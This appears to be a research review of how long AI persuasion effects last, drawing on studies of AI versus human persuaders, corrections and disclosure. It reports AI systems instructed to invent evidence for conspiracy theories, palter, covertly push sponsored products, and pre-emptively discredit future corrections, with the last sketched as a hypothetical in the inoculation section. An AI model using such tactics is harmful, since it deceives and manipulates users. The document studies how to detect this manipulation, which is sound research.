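
### Ten months after a contest between AI and humans

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Three of the paper's four experiments measured attitudes toward ten UK policy positions. Each participant exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by providing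 information.

The human persuaders included 132 laypeople, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

AI still moved people 8.2 points further than the laypeople did, 5.6 more than the tournament performers, 4.6 more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers. Forty-three debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written, but they remained 4.1 points behind it. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

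In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 of the original 4,055 people (about 69%) rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The table gives effects relative to the control group, in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Right after | 5 to 10 months later | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
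| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

At follow-up, the AI's effect was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not. The same proportion of people returned from the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for dropouts. They hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

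The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again, and neither effect was still detectable. Claude's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of it remained.

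The donation result doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds about the charity. Someone who gave in the spring may feel by the autumn that she has done her share. People asked to donate again face a new decision, unlike people asked the same opinion question again.

### How fast the effects fade

The table below puts the main results in order of delay.

| Study | Subject | Delay | Share of participants who returned | Retention share |
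|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments (leniency) | 14 to 16 days | 89% | About 100% |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | About 86% | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policy | 1 month | Not given here | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 84% | 26%, not significant |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Not given here | About 100% |
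| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policy | 5 to 10 months | About 69% | 14% |

These figures don't form a single curve because the subjects and methods differ. The two sets of UK policy experiments are the most comparable. In the 2025 experiment, people lost about 60% of the change in the first month. If they kept losing the remainder at that monthly rate, only 1% would be left after five months. The 2026 experiment found 14%, which suggests that most of the loss happens early and the rest fades slowly. This inference is rough because the models and participants differed, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from one month to ten at a constant rate.

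*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, also found effects that lasted for months. Participants talked with GPT-3.5 about legal markets in kidneys and about free trade. Stories, emotional appeals and two kinds of moral argument all changed attitudes at first. When the researcher examined each strategy separately, only stories still had an effect by seven weeks, but the combined change across strategies was still present at eighteen weeks.

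Repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested a version of this idea with universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's position whenever the subject could come up naturally. The final effect was only 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. But only 60% of these users had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned the policy, and they averaged two or three such conversations each. Because the opportunity arose so rarely in ordinary use, the experiment doesn't show what frequent persuasion would do.

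### Advertising and deep canvassing

A month is long compared with how long the effects of political advertising last. In a 2011 study by Alan Gerber and colleagues, the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let the researchers randomize where and when its television advertisements ran. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect had largely disappeared about a week later. Part of the difference may come from how much attention people gave, since an AI conversation takes much more of a person's time than an advertisement.

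Deep canvassing is a closer comparison. Canvassers hold a longer conversation on the doorstep, listen without judging and invite voters to connect the issue with their own experience. In a 2016 experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, canvassers in Miami asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The conversations took about ten minutes and reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In later experiments, some about immigrants, Kalla and Broockman found effects that lasted at least four months.

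Human conversation can therefore have lasting effects, and the 5% retention share in the UK contest isn't a general limit on human persuasion. In the contest, strangers exchanged text messages about policy, which is very different from a doorstep conversation about prejudice. Its follow-up also came months later than those in the canvassing experiments, so it's unclear how much of the canvassers' effect would have lasted ten months.

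### Careful thought and lasting change

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, gives psychologists a reason to expect well-considered opinions to last. In this model, people differ in how much they elaborate on a message, or think about its content. Someone with the motivation and ability to elaborate checks the arguments against what she knows and thinks of objections. Someone without them may rely on cues such as the speaker's confidence or the number of arguments.

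Both kinds of processing can produce the same immediate change in opinion. The model predicts that change based on elaboration will last longer, because the person has connected the new opinion to other things she knows. If she forgets one argument, she can still reconstruct her view from the others. A person who was merely impressed by a confident speaker has few other reasons to keep the new opinion once the impression fades.

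In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty compared how long attitude change lasted in people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. An advertisement made both groups similarly favourable toward an answering machine, but two days later the people who enjoy thinking had kept more of their new attitude.

In the UK contest, AI retained at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as the human persuaders did, although on this account its effect might have been expected to fade faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, whereas the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's speed and length may have left people less opportunity to examine its claims and think of counterarguments. The number of claims might also have made the AI more convincing. In an earlier experiment by Petty and Cacioppo,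 students who would not be affected by a proposed exam found nine arguments more convincing than three, even when the arguments were weak. An AI system that makes 37 claims in one conversation might persuade people in the same way.

This result is only weak evidence against the model, because the researchers did not measure how carefully people thought. Participants felt they learned more from the unrestricted AI than from the restricted one, so the long messages may have prompted more thought, not less. The retention shares are also imprecise. Dividing the follow-up confidence intervals by the immediate effects gives a range of about 3% to 26% for AI and −15% to 26% for humans, so the true share could be larger for humans.

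The Waterloo thesis found that people with a vivid memory of the interaction had changed their attitudes more, while accurate memory of the argument made no difference. This is compatible with careful thought, because the elaboration likelihood model gives more weight to people's thoughts in response to a message than to their memory of it. A person may remember her conclusion about the chatbot's argument after forgetting the argument itself.

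Even if the model is right, lasting change doesn't prove that people thought carefully. Opinions can also last because people hear the same claim often, declare their view publicly or join a group that shares it. Careful thought doesn't guarantee a true conclusion either. Suppose a mother believes the invented hospital study about asthma and works out what it means for her son, his school and the road outside. This connects the false claim to more of her beliefs, which, under the model, should make her believe it for longer.

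### The sleeper effect

Persuasion sometimes grows with time, a pattern psychologists call the sleeper effect. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield showed American soldiers a film about the Battle of Britain. On some questions, the film's effect was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

The usual explanation involves a discounting cue, which is a reason to dismiss a message, such as an untrustworthy source. At first the cue makes the message less persuasive. Later, people remember the message but no longer connect it with the reason for doubting it, so it becomes more persuasive.

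Suppose residents read a leaflet in favour of the traffic charge. Those who read only the leaflet become 10 points more supportive, and 5 of those points remain after six weeks. Others learn straight afterwards that a company selling toll cameras wrote it, and their support rises by only 2 points. If their support is 5 points above its starting level six weeks later, a sleeper effect has occurred. If it is still 2 points above, the gap between the groups has narrowed only because the first group's support has faded.

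The sleeper effect was hard to reproduce. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald failed to find it in a series of experiments in 1974 and asked whether researchers should abandon the idea. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it does occur, but only when both the arguments and the discounting cue (the reason to doubt the message) make a strong first impression. The increase in persuasion over time was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the discounting cue only after receiving it. Careful thought can therefore help a discredited message regain influence, because people remember the arguments they thought about better than the warning that followed.

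The AI follow-ups don't provide a clear example of a sleeper effect. Teng and colleagues measured a shift in moral judgments that appeared to grow, but it involved no discounting cue, and the growth disappears when the control ratings are subtracted. Lin and colleagues' persistence coefficient could miss a sleeper effect because it tracks only the change people showed immediately.

Labelling a message as AI-generated probably doesn't create the conditions for persuasion to grow over time, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such labels don't reduce persuasion to begin with. Revealing after a conversation that the AI system lied is closer to the conditions under which the meta-analysis found the most growth. Researchers who reveal this should therefore measure beliefs again several weeks later, even if the disclosure seems to have worked that day.

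### What lasting change is evidence of

Participants in persuasion experiments may move the slider to please the researchers, or without paying much attention. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such behavior is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months. A participant who was only being polite has little reason to give the same answer ten months later, when she may not remember which side her partner took.

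This argument applies only to the change that remains, so it suggests that 1.9 of the original 12.9 points reflected a real change of opinion. The other 11 points may have been real change that faded, politeness, or both. The argument is also stronger after a long delay, because two weeks after rating eight acts, people may remember some of their answers and repeat them for consistency. Retaining 100% of the change at two weeks can therefore be less informative than retaining 14% after ten months.

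Lasting change is much weaker evidence that a belief is true, because how long a belief survives depends partly on what people hear afterwards. If an AI system gives a resident correct traffic figures, opponents of the charge may dispute them in the local paper every week until she no longer trusts them. She may go on believing in a hospital study that the system invented, because nobody else in town has heard of it and can correct her.

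The study of accurate rebuttals to conspiracy theories shows that honest persuasion can last, but it had no dishonest version for comparison. None of these follow-ups randomly assigned people to honest or deceptive arguments for the same position, so none provided a known-groups test of whether persistence differs between the two.

Fading also complicates surveys that ask people whether they are glad to have changed their minds. By ten months, most of the average change in the UK contest had disappeared, so many participants may no longer have held the opinion they had formed in the conversation. The question would make little sense to them. Researchers have to either ask it before the change fades or show people their earlier answers and ask them to judge an opinion they no longer hold.

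## Exposing people to counterarguments and corrections

After most persuasion experiments, the objections people hear depend on chance. One resident might read a hostile column about the traffic charge the next morning, while another hears nothing more about it for a year. Counter-exposure makes the challenge part of the experiment. After an AI system persuades people, researchers show them the opposing case or a correction and ask everyone to rate the statement again.

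The reasoning behind the extra step goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we may rely on an opinion only if others have had every chance to refute it and have failed. But it isn't safe to infer that a belief that survives strong objections rests on more than a chatbot's fluency, or that one that collapses at the first objection was poorly supported.

A counterargument gives a reason against the conclusion, for example that the charge would drive customers away from the town's shops, while a correction removes a reason for it, for example by revealing that nobody carried out the hospital study about asthma. Someone could accept the correction and still support the charge because of its effect on traffic.

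In the town study, suppose both groups read a leaflet against the charge after their conversations:

| | Right after the conversation | After the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 52 | 45 |
| Active control | 41 | 38 |
| Difference | 11 | 7 |

Of the 11-point effect, 7 points (about 64%) remain. The control group has to read the leaflet too, because the leaflet lowers support even among people who never heard the AI system's case. If the control group had skipped it and stayed at 41, the remaining difference would have been only 4 points, and the researchers would have blamed the AI system's arguments for a drop that the leaflet causes in anyone.

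### Conspiracy theories, argued and then corrected

Four experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories, with 3,996 American participants in total, come closest to applying this design to both honest and deceptive persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported three of them in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and all four in another version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

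The analysis kept only people whose initial belief in their chosen theory was between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale. Software randomly chose whether the model would argue for or against the theory, and participants could send up to ten messages. The instructions in the first experiment explicitly allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. After hearing about supposed classified documents and laboratory findings, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour.

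Belief moved by 12 to 14 points on average in either direction. In the first experiment, however, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes, but present this as a possibility for further research.

The researchers then corrected the people whom the model had misled. Participants first read that the AI system might have given them false information, and they had to answer questions to show they had understood. Next, they talked with a second AI system, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell 17.7 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. These figures and the original rise come from different statistical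 models, so they don't add up exactly. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief fell 14.6 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the deception. But the second AI system was also persuading people, so a return to their starting level doesn't show that the deception had no remaining effect. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. Those who were misled and then corrected finished about 6 and 10 points higher than this group.

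That gap may be a lingering effect of the deception. It may also reflect differences between the conversations. The correcting system had to rebut particular claims instead of making the strongest case against the theory, and participants could leave after one message. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that received the correction without the original deception.

The correction may also have left some side effects in place. The model's arguments for one conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in others it hadn't discussed. After the correction, participants rated only the original theory again, so the results don't show whether their increased belief in the others remained.

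### What accuracy changed

Requiring accuracy in the third experiment sharply reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by about 11 points. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it started out arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did as instructed, its effect was two-thirds smaller than the same model's effect without the accuracy requirement.

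Costello and colleagues describe the remaining persuasion as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Even when its claims were accurate, the model could pick out suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them. Belief also rose by 8 to 13 points in the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations in each experiment. A correction for these people would have to supply the missing context, because a list of false claims would do little.

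Participants liked the misleading model better. In the first experiment, they rated it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the model that argued against the theories. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it supported a suspicion they already had. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one.

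These experiments provide the groups for a known-groups test, but not the later judgment that the test is meant to check. In the first three, participants rated their belief after the correction but did not report whether they accepted how the AI system had influenced them, and the honestly persuaded group faced no challenge. The fourth experiment gave both groups a correction, but the challenges were unequal because an accurate conversation contains little to correct. For an equal challenge, a capable opponent would have to argue for the conspiracy theory to people who had just heard an honest case against it. The first experiment suggests that many of them would be persuaded.

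The correction also combined a rebuttal with the news that the AI system had misled people, and the news alone may have had an effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on policy issues by 6.8 points. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI system would try to persuade them did not make its arguments against conspiracy theories detectably less persuasive.

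### Corrections that people remember but don't use

Psychologists have found that false information can keep influencing people's reasoning after they have accepted a correction. They call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still brought up the paint and gas when they explained features of the fire. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

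People seem to prefer relying on a discredited explanation to having none. A resident might agree that the hospital study was invented, but still predict more asthma cases if the council drops the charge. If researchers asked only whether she believed the study, they would record a successful correction. They should also ask her to explain or predict something that depends on the false claim, and compare her answers with those of people who never heard it.

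Corrections usually reduce the influence of misinformation without eliminating it. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small influence, on average, after it was corrected. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the misinformation, and less well after a delay or when people had heard the false claim repeatedly.

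The conspiracy experiments tested correction under favourable conditions. Participants received a detailed correction within minutes, from a system much like the one that had misled them, and before the false claims had been repeated elsewhere. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may hear a correction weeks later from a newspaper they distrust, or may never hear one. The 17.7-point reversal is better read as evidence of what correction can achieve under good conditions than as an estimate of its usual effect.

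### When the last speaker wins

In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments on how people respond to competing arguments, including one about a proposal to limit a city's growth. They first had people rate how effective various arguments were, then showed participants different combinations of strong and weak ones. A strong argument beat a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often. When participants saw strong arguments on both sides, the arguments roughly cancelled out.

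In this research, a strong argument is one that people find convincing. Chong and Druckman warned that such an argument could rest on exaggeration or lies. People may therefore abandon a sound belief because they heard a clever falsehood, or keep a false one because the case against it was dull.

In 2010, Chong and Druckman reported two further experiments in which competing messages arrived either together or days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together again neutralized each other. When they arrived apart, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who evaluated each message carefully as they received it tended instead to keep their earlier opinion.

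The last message in a short sequence can also have extra influence. In *A series of persuasive events*, Nai and Seeberg showed Danish survey respondents a positive or a negative political message on each of three issues, giving eight possible sequences. The overall balance of messages affected how people rated the parties, but the last message also had an effect, regardless of the balance of the earlier ones.

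The advantage of speaking last depends on when researchers measure opinions. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed this in 1959 using the two sides of a trial for damages. When a week separated the two sides and participants gave their verdict straight after the second, the second side had a clear advantage. When participants heard both sides in one sitting and gave their verdict a week later, the first side had the advantage. Researchers who present an objection in a persuasion study and immediately repeat the survey may therefore mistake recency for reflection. Surveying participants again a week or more later, when neither side is fresh, would help distinguish the two.

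Experiments usually force people to read the opposing case, which is another complication. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) pointed out that earlier research had mostly measured opinion at a single moment, and they ran a study over time in which some people could choose what to read about health care policy. Participants who had this choice held on to the opinion they had formed from the first message and rejected later ones. A belief that people give up in an experiment might therefore survive in daily life, where they can avoid the objections.

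### Preparing people to resist

A persuader can also prepare people for objections. The psychologist William McGuire called this inoculation, after vaccines that expose the body to a weakened germ. In 1961, he and Demetrios Papageorgis studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some participants received more arguments for a belief, while others received arguments against it along with refutations. Two days later, everyone read a strong attack on the belief. Participants who had seen objections refuted resisted the attack much better than those who had received only supporting arguments.

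*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which found that inoculated people also resisted arguments the treatment hadn't covered. This makes it harder to tell why a belief survives a new objection. The person may have no answer to it and resist only because she has learned to expect attacks.

Misleading counterarguments can weaken even true beliefs, but inoculation can help protect them. In a 2017 experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, which raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 points. Almost the entire gain disappeared among those who then saw, without any warning, a misleading petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed. About two-thirds of the gain survived among people who first received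 a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition.

A manipulative AI system could use the same technique. It might invent the hospital study and add that motoring groups will soon call it a fake, as they do with all inconvenient research. A resident who later reads a correct report that the study doesn't exist would recognize the accusation and dismiss it. She would keep her belief because the system had led her to see the correction as evidence for its story.

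An honest system might also discuss objections in advance. If it answers what critics say, a belief that later survives their counterarguments can reflect understanding. If a system instead gives people a reason not to listen to critics, the belief's survival is a sign of the manipulation that researchers are trying to detect.

Researchers have also begun inoculating people against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people saw before the conversation, and one experiment added information about the model's motives. A warning that made people resist everything would protect them from lies but also make them harder to teach. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a more selective effect from an exercise in which participants played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, they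 resisted potentially manipulative persuasion more, yet viewed ethical recommendations from AI more favourably. Counter-exposure also needs to be selective, weakening beliefs based on deception more than beliefs based on good evidence.

### Telling the explanations apart

To find out whether counter-exposure is selective in this way, researchers also have to test it on people who were persuaded honestly. They could randomly assign people to an honest or a deceptive case for the traffic charge, adjusting the two cases until they had the same immediate effect. Matching the effects looks feasible. In *Just the Facts*, a model that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade still reduced conspiracy belief by 11.6 points, about as much as a model told to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments also found that fabrication did not make a model more persuasive.

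Each group would then split again and receive different challenges. The results might look like this, where each figure is the number of points remaining from an 11-point effect, measured against control participants who received the same challenge:

| Challenge | After honest persuasion | After deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak opposing case | 9 | 9 |
| Strong opposing case | 5 | 5 |
| Check of every factual claim | 11 | 3 |

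In these invented results, only the fact-check separates the groups. We can't tell whether the persuasion was honest from whether it survives the opposing case, because the leaflet about shops never mentions asthma and so gives people no reason to doubt the fake study.

The fact-checkers already knew which claims were false, but they could not have known how much people relied on them. If support had stayed at 10 points after the correction, that would have shown that people's new opinion didn't depend on the invented study, perhaps because accurate traffic figures had persuaded them. Inventing the study would still count against the system.

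Most evaluations don't begin with a list of false claims to correct, so researchers could instead give an opposing AI system the transcript and a search engine, and ask it to find weaknesses in the case without telling it whether the case was honest. Results from people who heard an honest argument would show how often the critic talks people out of a sound belief. If 80% of people abandon their new opinion after deception and 20% after honest argument, abandoning it is four times as likely after deception. If the second figure is 60%, the ratio is only about 1.3, and an abandoned opinion is weak evidence of deception because the critic is also persuasive against honest arguments.

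Randomizing the order would show how much of the result comes from speaking last. Half the participants would hear the opposing case before the persuasive conversation and half after it. Suppose support for the charge ends at 50 when the persuader speaks last and at 42 when the critic does. Everyone heard the same two cases, so the 8-point gap is an effect of order. Deliberative polls avoid some of this problem by having people discuss both sides together. The order is harder to reverse for corrections, because a correction given before the false claim is an inoculation.

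Researchers also need to vary the source of the criticism, for example by attributing the same text to the town's auditors, a motoring group or another AI system. If the belief survives criticism from the motoring group but not from the auditors, people are responding to the source as well as the text. That may be sensible, because auditors are more likely to have checked the figures. But if the gap appears only among people whom the AI system had warned about motoring groups, the system has taught them to ignore those groups. To test this, researchers would randomly assign whether the AI system may comment on its critics and keep the rest of its case the same.

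## Telling people how they were influenced and asking again

In a correction, researchers tell a resident that nobody carried out the hospital study about asthma. In a disclosure, they also tell her what instructions the AI system had in her conversation, which techniques it used and which claims it invented. They can then ask whether she accepts being influenced in that way. They can also offer a re-choice, in which she makes a decision again knowing what influenced her the first time.

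Telling a participant how she was influenced and asking again should address approval that depends on her not knowing about the influence. But it only works if she can connect what she is told to herself. If she believes she has always supported the traffic charge, she may think the disclosure applies only to other participants.

### Misremembering a former opinion

People are poor at noticing that their opinions have changed. In a 1970 experiment, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked university students how much control students should have over the courses on offer. A week later, the students wrote essays against their own position, which changed the opinions of those who felt they had written freely. The researchers then asked some students for their current opinion and others to recall their answer from the week before. The recalled answers matched the new opinions, so students who had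 changed their minds seemed to think they had held the new view all along.

Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams found something similar with written arguments in 2018. They recorded people's beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and in a later session had them read a one-sided text. People were more likely to change their belief if the text contradicted it. When they tried to recall their original beliefs, they tended to remember them as closer to their current ones than they had been.

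This is a problem for a survey that asks "Are you glad you changed your mind?" Suppose a resident moved from 40 to 52 on the traffic charge but remembers starting at 50. She will answer as if the AI system had moved her by 2 points rather than 12, and that may well not bother her. Researchers can easily correct this in persuasion studies by showing her the first rating they recorded. But people also accept records of opinions they never held.

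### Defending answers they never gave

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, sometimes mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only that woman had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

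People can also fail to notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed the wording of two statements after people had rated them, so that their ratings expressed the opposite opinion. When the researchers went through the answers with them, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

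Strandberg and colleagues (2018) then tested whether the false answers had lasting effects. They secretly altered some of the participants' answers about political issues, and the participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When participants rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to give reasons for their supposed opinion.

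This result is a reason for caution about follow-up surveys, which often ask people to explain their views. A question such as "Why do you approve of how the AI system changed your mind?" could produce some of the approval it is supposed to measure. Researchers can check for this by asking a random half of participants for reasons and comparing the two halves' approval at a later date. Surveys should also ask whether people approve before asking them why.

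Researchers could use choice blindness to test endorsement surveys. They would show most participants their true first rating, and show a small random group a false one that implied a change they had never made. If 70% approved of the real change and 65% approved of the false one, their approval would have very little to do with the conversation. The researchers would have to tell the second group the truth immediately afterwards, because Strandberg's experiments suggest that the false record could itself change people's opinions.

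### What people notice about an AI persuader

People are better at reporting what an AI system did than how it affected them. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* compared eight versions of the procedure for arguing people out of a conspiracy theory. In one version, the researchers told the AI system to persuade without evidence or reasoning. After the final rating, people whose belief had fallen explained what they had found persuasive, and the others explained why they had not been persuaded. A language model then sorted the answers into themes without being told which version each person had seen.

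In the version without evidence, 5.2% of participants credited the AI system with facts, logic or good counterarguments, compared with 34.5% across the other versions. Participants in that version also complained more often that the AI system gave too little evidence (18.1% against 7.3%) or strayed from the subject (24.1% against 4.3%). These accounts therefore pass a small known-groups test, since they differed as expected between conversations with and without evidence. Complaints of bias and distrust of AI were about equally common in both groups.

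The accounts were less reliable about whether people had changed their minds. Some people denied having been persuaded even though their belief had fallen slightly. Others, whose belief had not fallen, called the AI system persuasive or said they had moved the slider by mistake. A few said they already agreed with the AI system, although it had argued against them. The wording of the question also depended on which way the slider had moved, so some participants read that they had found something persuasive before being asked what it was.

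People also notice that a conversation contains factual claims much more easily than they notice which ones are false. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling of having been deceived, so one accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the other. Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot.

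Participants gave these ratings with some care. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while enjoyment fell by only about 6. People could tell that they were getting less information, but they couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether the information was true.

A person who has been persuaded may also rate the persuader more highly on everything. In the charity experiment, the researchers told Claude to use only one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves. Participants still rated it above the professional canvassers on all seven techniques in the questionnaire, including getting them to plan how they would give and making them think about later regret. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a general sense of having been convinced may partly explain these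 ratings. If so, asking people which techniques an AI system used on them is unreliable, and researchers should take the facts for a disclosure from the transcript and the system's instructions instead.

### A bookseller with something to promote

The clearest test of telling people how they were influenced and then asking them to choose again is a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose an e-book to receive after the study. Participants chose from 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly picked one in five of the books each person saw to be sponsored.

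Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked with a shopping assistant that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For one group, the assistant put the sponsored book first but showed only the catalogue's descriptions. For another, the researchers told it to push people toward the sponsored book without revealing this. The assistant also tried to persuade the remaining two groups. One of them received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label. For the other, the researchers told the assistant to be subtle enough to escape notice.

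When people used search, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. Neutral chat raised this only to 26.8%, but persuasive chat raised it to 61.2%. The label and warning made little difference (55.5%), while the instruction to be subtle reduced it to 40.7%.

The assistant promoted the sponsored books mostly without lying. It used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all of them and few others, and it often explained why a sponsored book suited the reader's tastes. It attached caveats to the other books or described them in a few flat words. In a statistical analysis of the conversations, this neglect of the other books was more closely associated with choosing the sponsored book than any kind of praise was. The researchers did not assign the techniques at random, so the association may not be causal.

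Only 22.3% of the people the assistant had tried to persuade reported any bias in its recommendations, though those who did could usually identify the promoted books. Even with labels and a warning, 39.9% reported bias.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. After that, Salvi and colleagues told them the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. The researchers had predicted that people's decisions would not change.

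| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book before disclosure | Kept it after disclosure | Keepers who switched to cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 (8%) |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 (11%) |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 (17%) |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 (15%) |
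| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 (16%) |

The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. A few people switched from cash to the book, so the net changes are slightly smaller than one would expect from the last column. About five in six of the people who had kept their book kept it again, even after learning what the assistant had been doing.

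Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion produced genuine conviction, because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money. They point out that the persuaded groups kept their books at least as often as people who had chosen by search, and were about as confident that the book would suit them (3.8 out of 5, against 3.9 for search).

### What the second choice can show

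Keeping the book is a reasonable response to this disclosure. Because the software assigned sponsorship at random, a sponsored book was no worse a match for the reader than any other. The disclosure did remove the assistant's praise as a reason to want it. Suppose a reader would have given herself a 50% chance of enjoying a novel based on its catalogue description, and the assistant's praise raised that to 70%. Learning that the praise was paid for should bring her back to 50%. If a 50% chance of enjoying the book is still worth more than a dollar to her, she will keep it, even if she fully understands the disclosure and resents the assistant.

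The 5-point fall therefore depends heavily on how many people valued their book at close to a dollar. In a pilot study, Salvi and colleagues offered $2 and almost everyone took the money, so they lowered the amount. With a different sum, the same disclosure might have produced a fall of 2 points or 10.

Participants could also exchange their book only for cash, not for another book. The assistant's most effective technique seems to have been underselling the other books, so participants who regretted their choice would most naturally wish they had looked at the others. A reader might value the sponsored book at $4 when she would have valued a neglected one at $6. The assistant cost her $2, but she will turn down the dollar both before and after disclosure. Her decision counts as standing by her choice, although she would swap the book for the other one if she could.

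In the main persuasion group, 62% of participants had already taken the cash the first time, so they had no book to give up and could not show a change of mind. Some of the others had chosen an unsponsored book, so the disclosure gave them less reason to reconsider. The published figures don't separate them from those who had chosen a sponsored book. If people who chose sponsored and unsponsored books were equally likely to keep them, about 93 of the 152 people who first kept a book had a sponsored one. If all 26 people who later switched to cash were among those 93, the share who changed their minds would be 28%, rather than the 17% for all 152.

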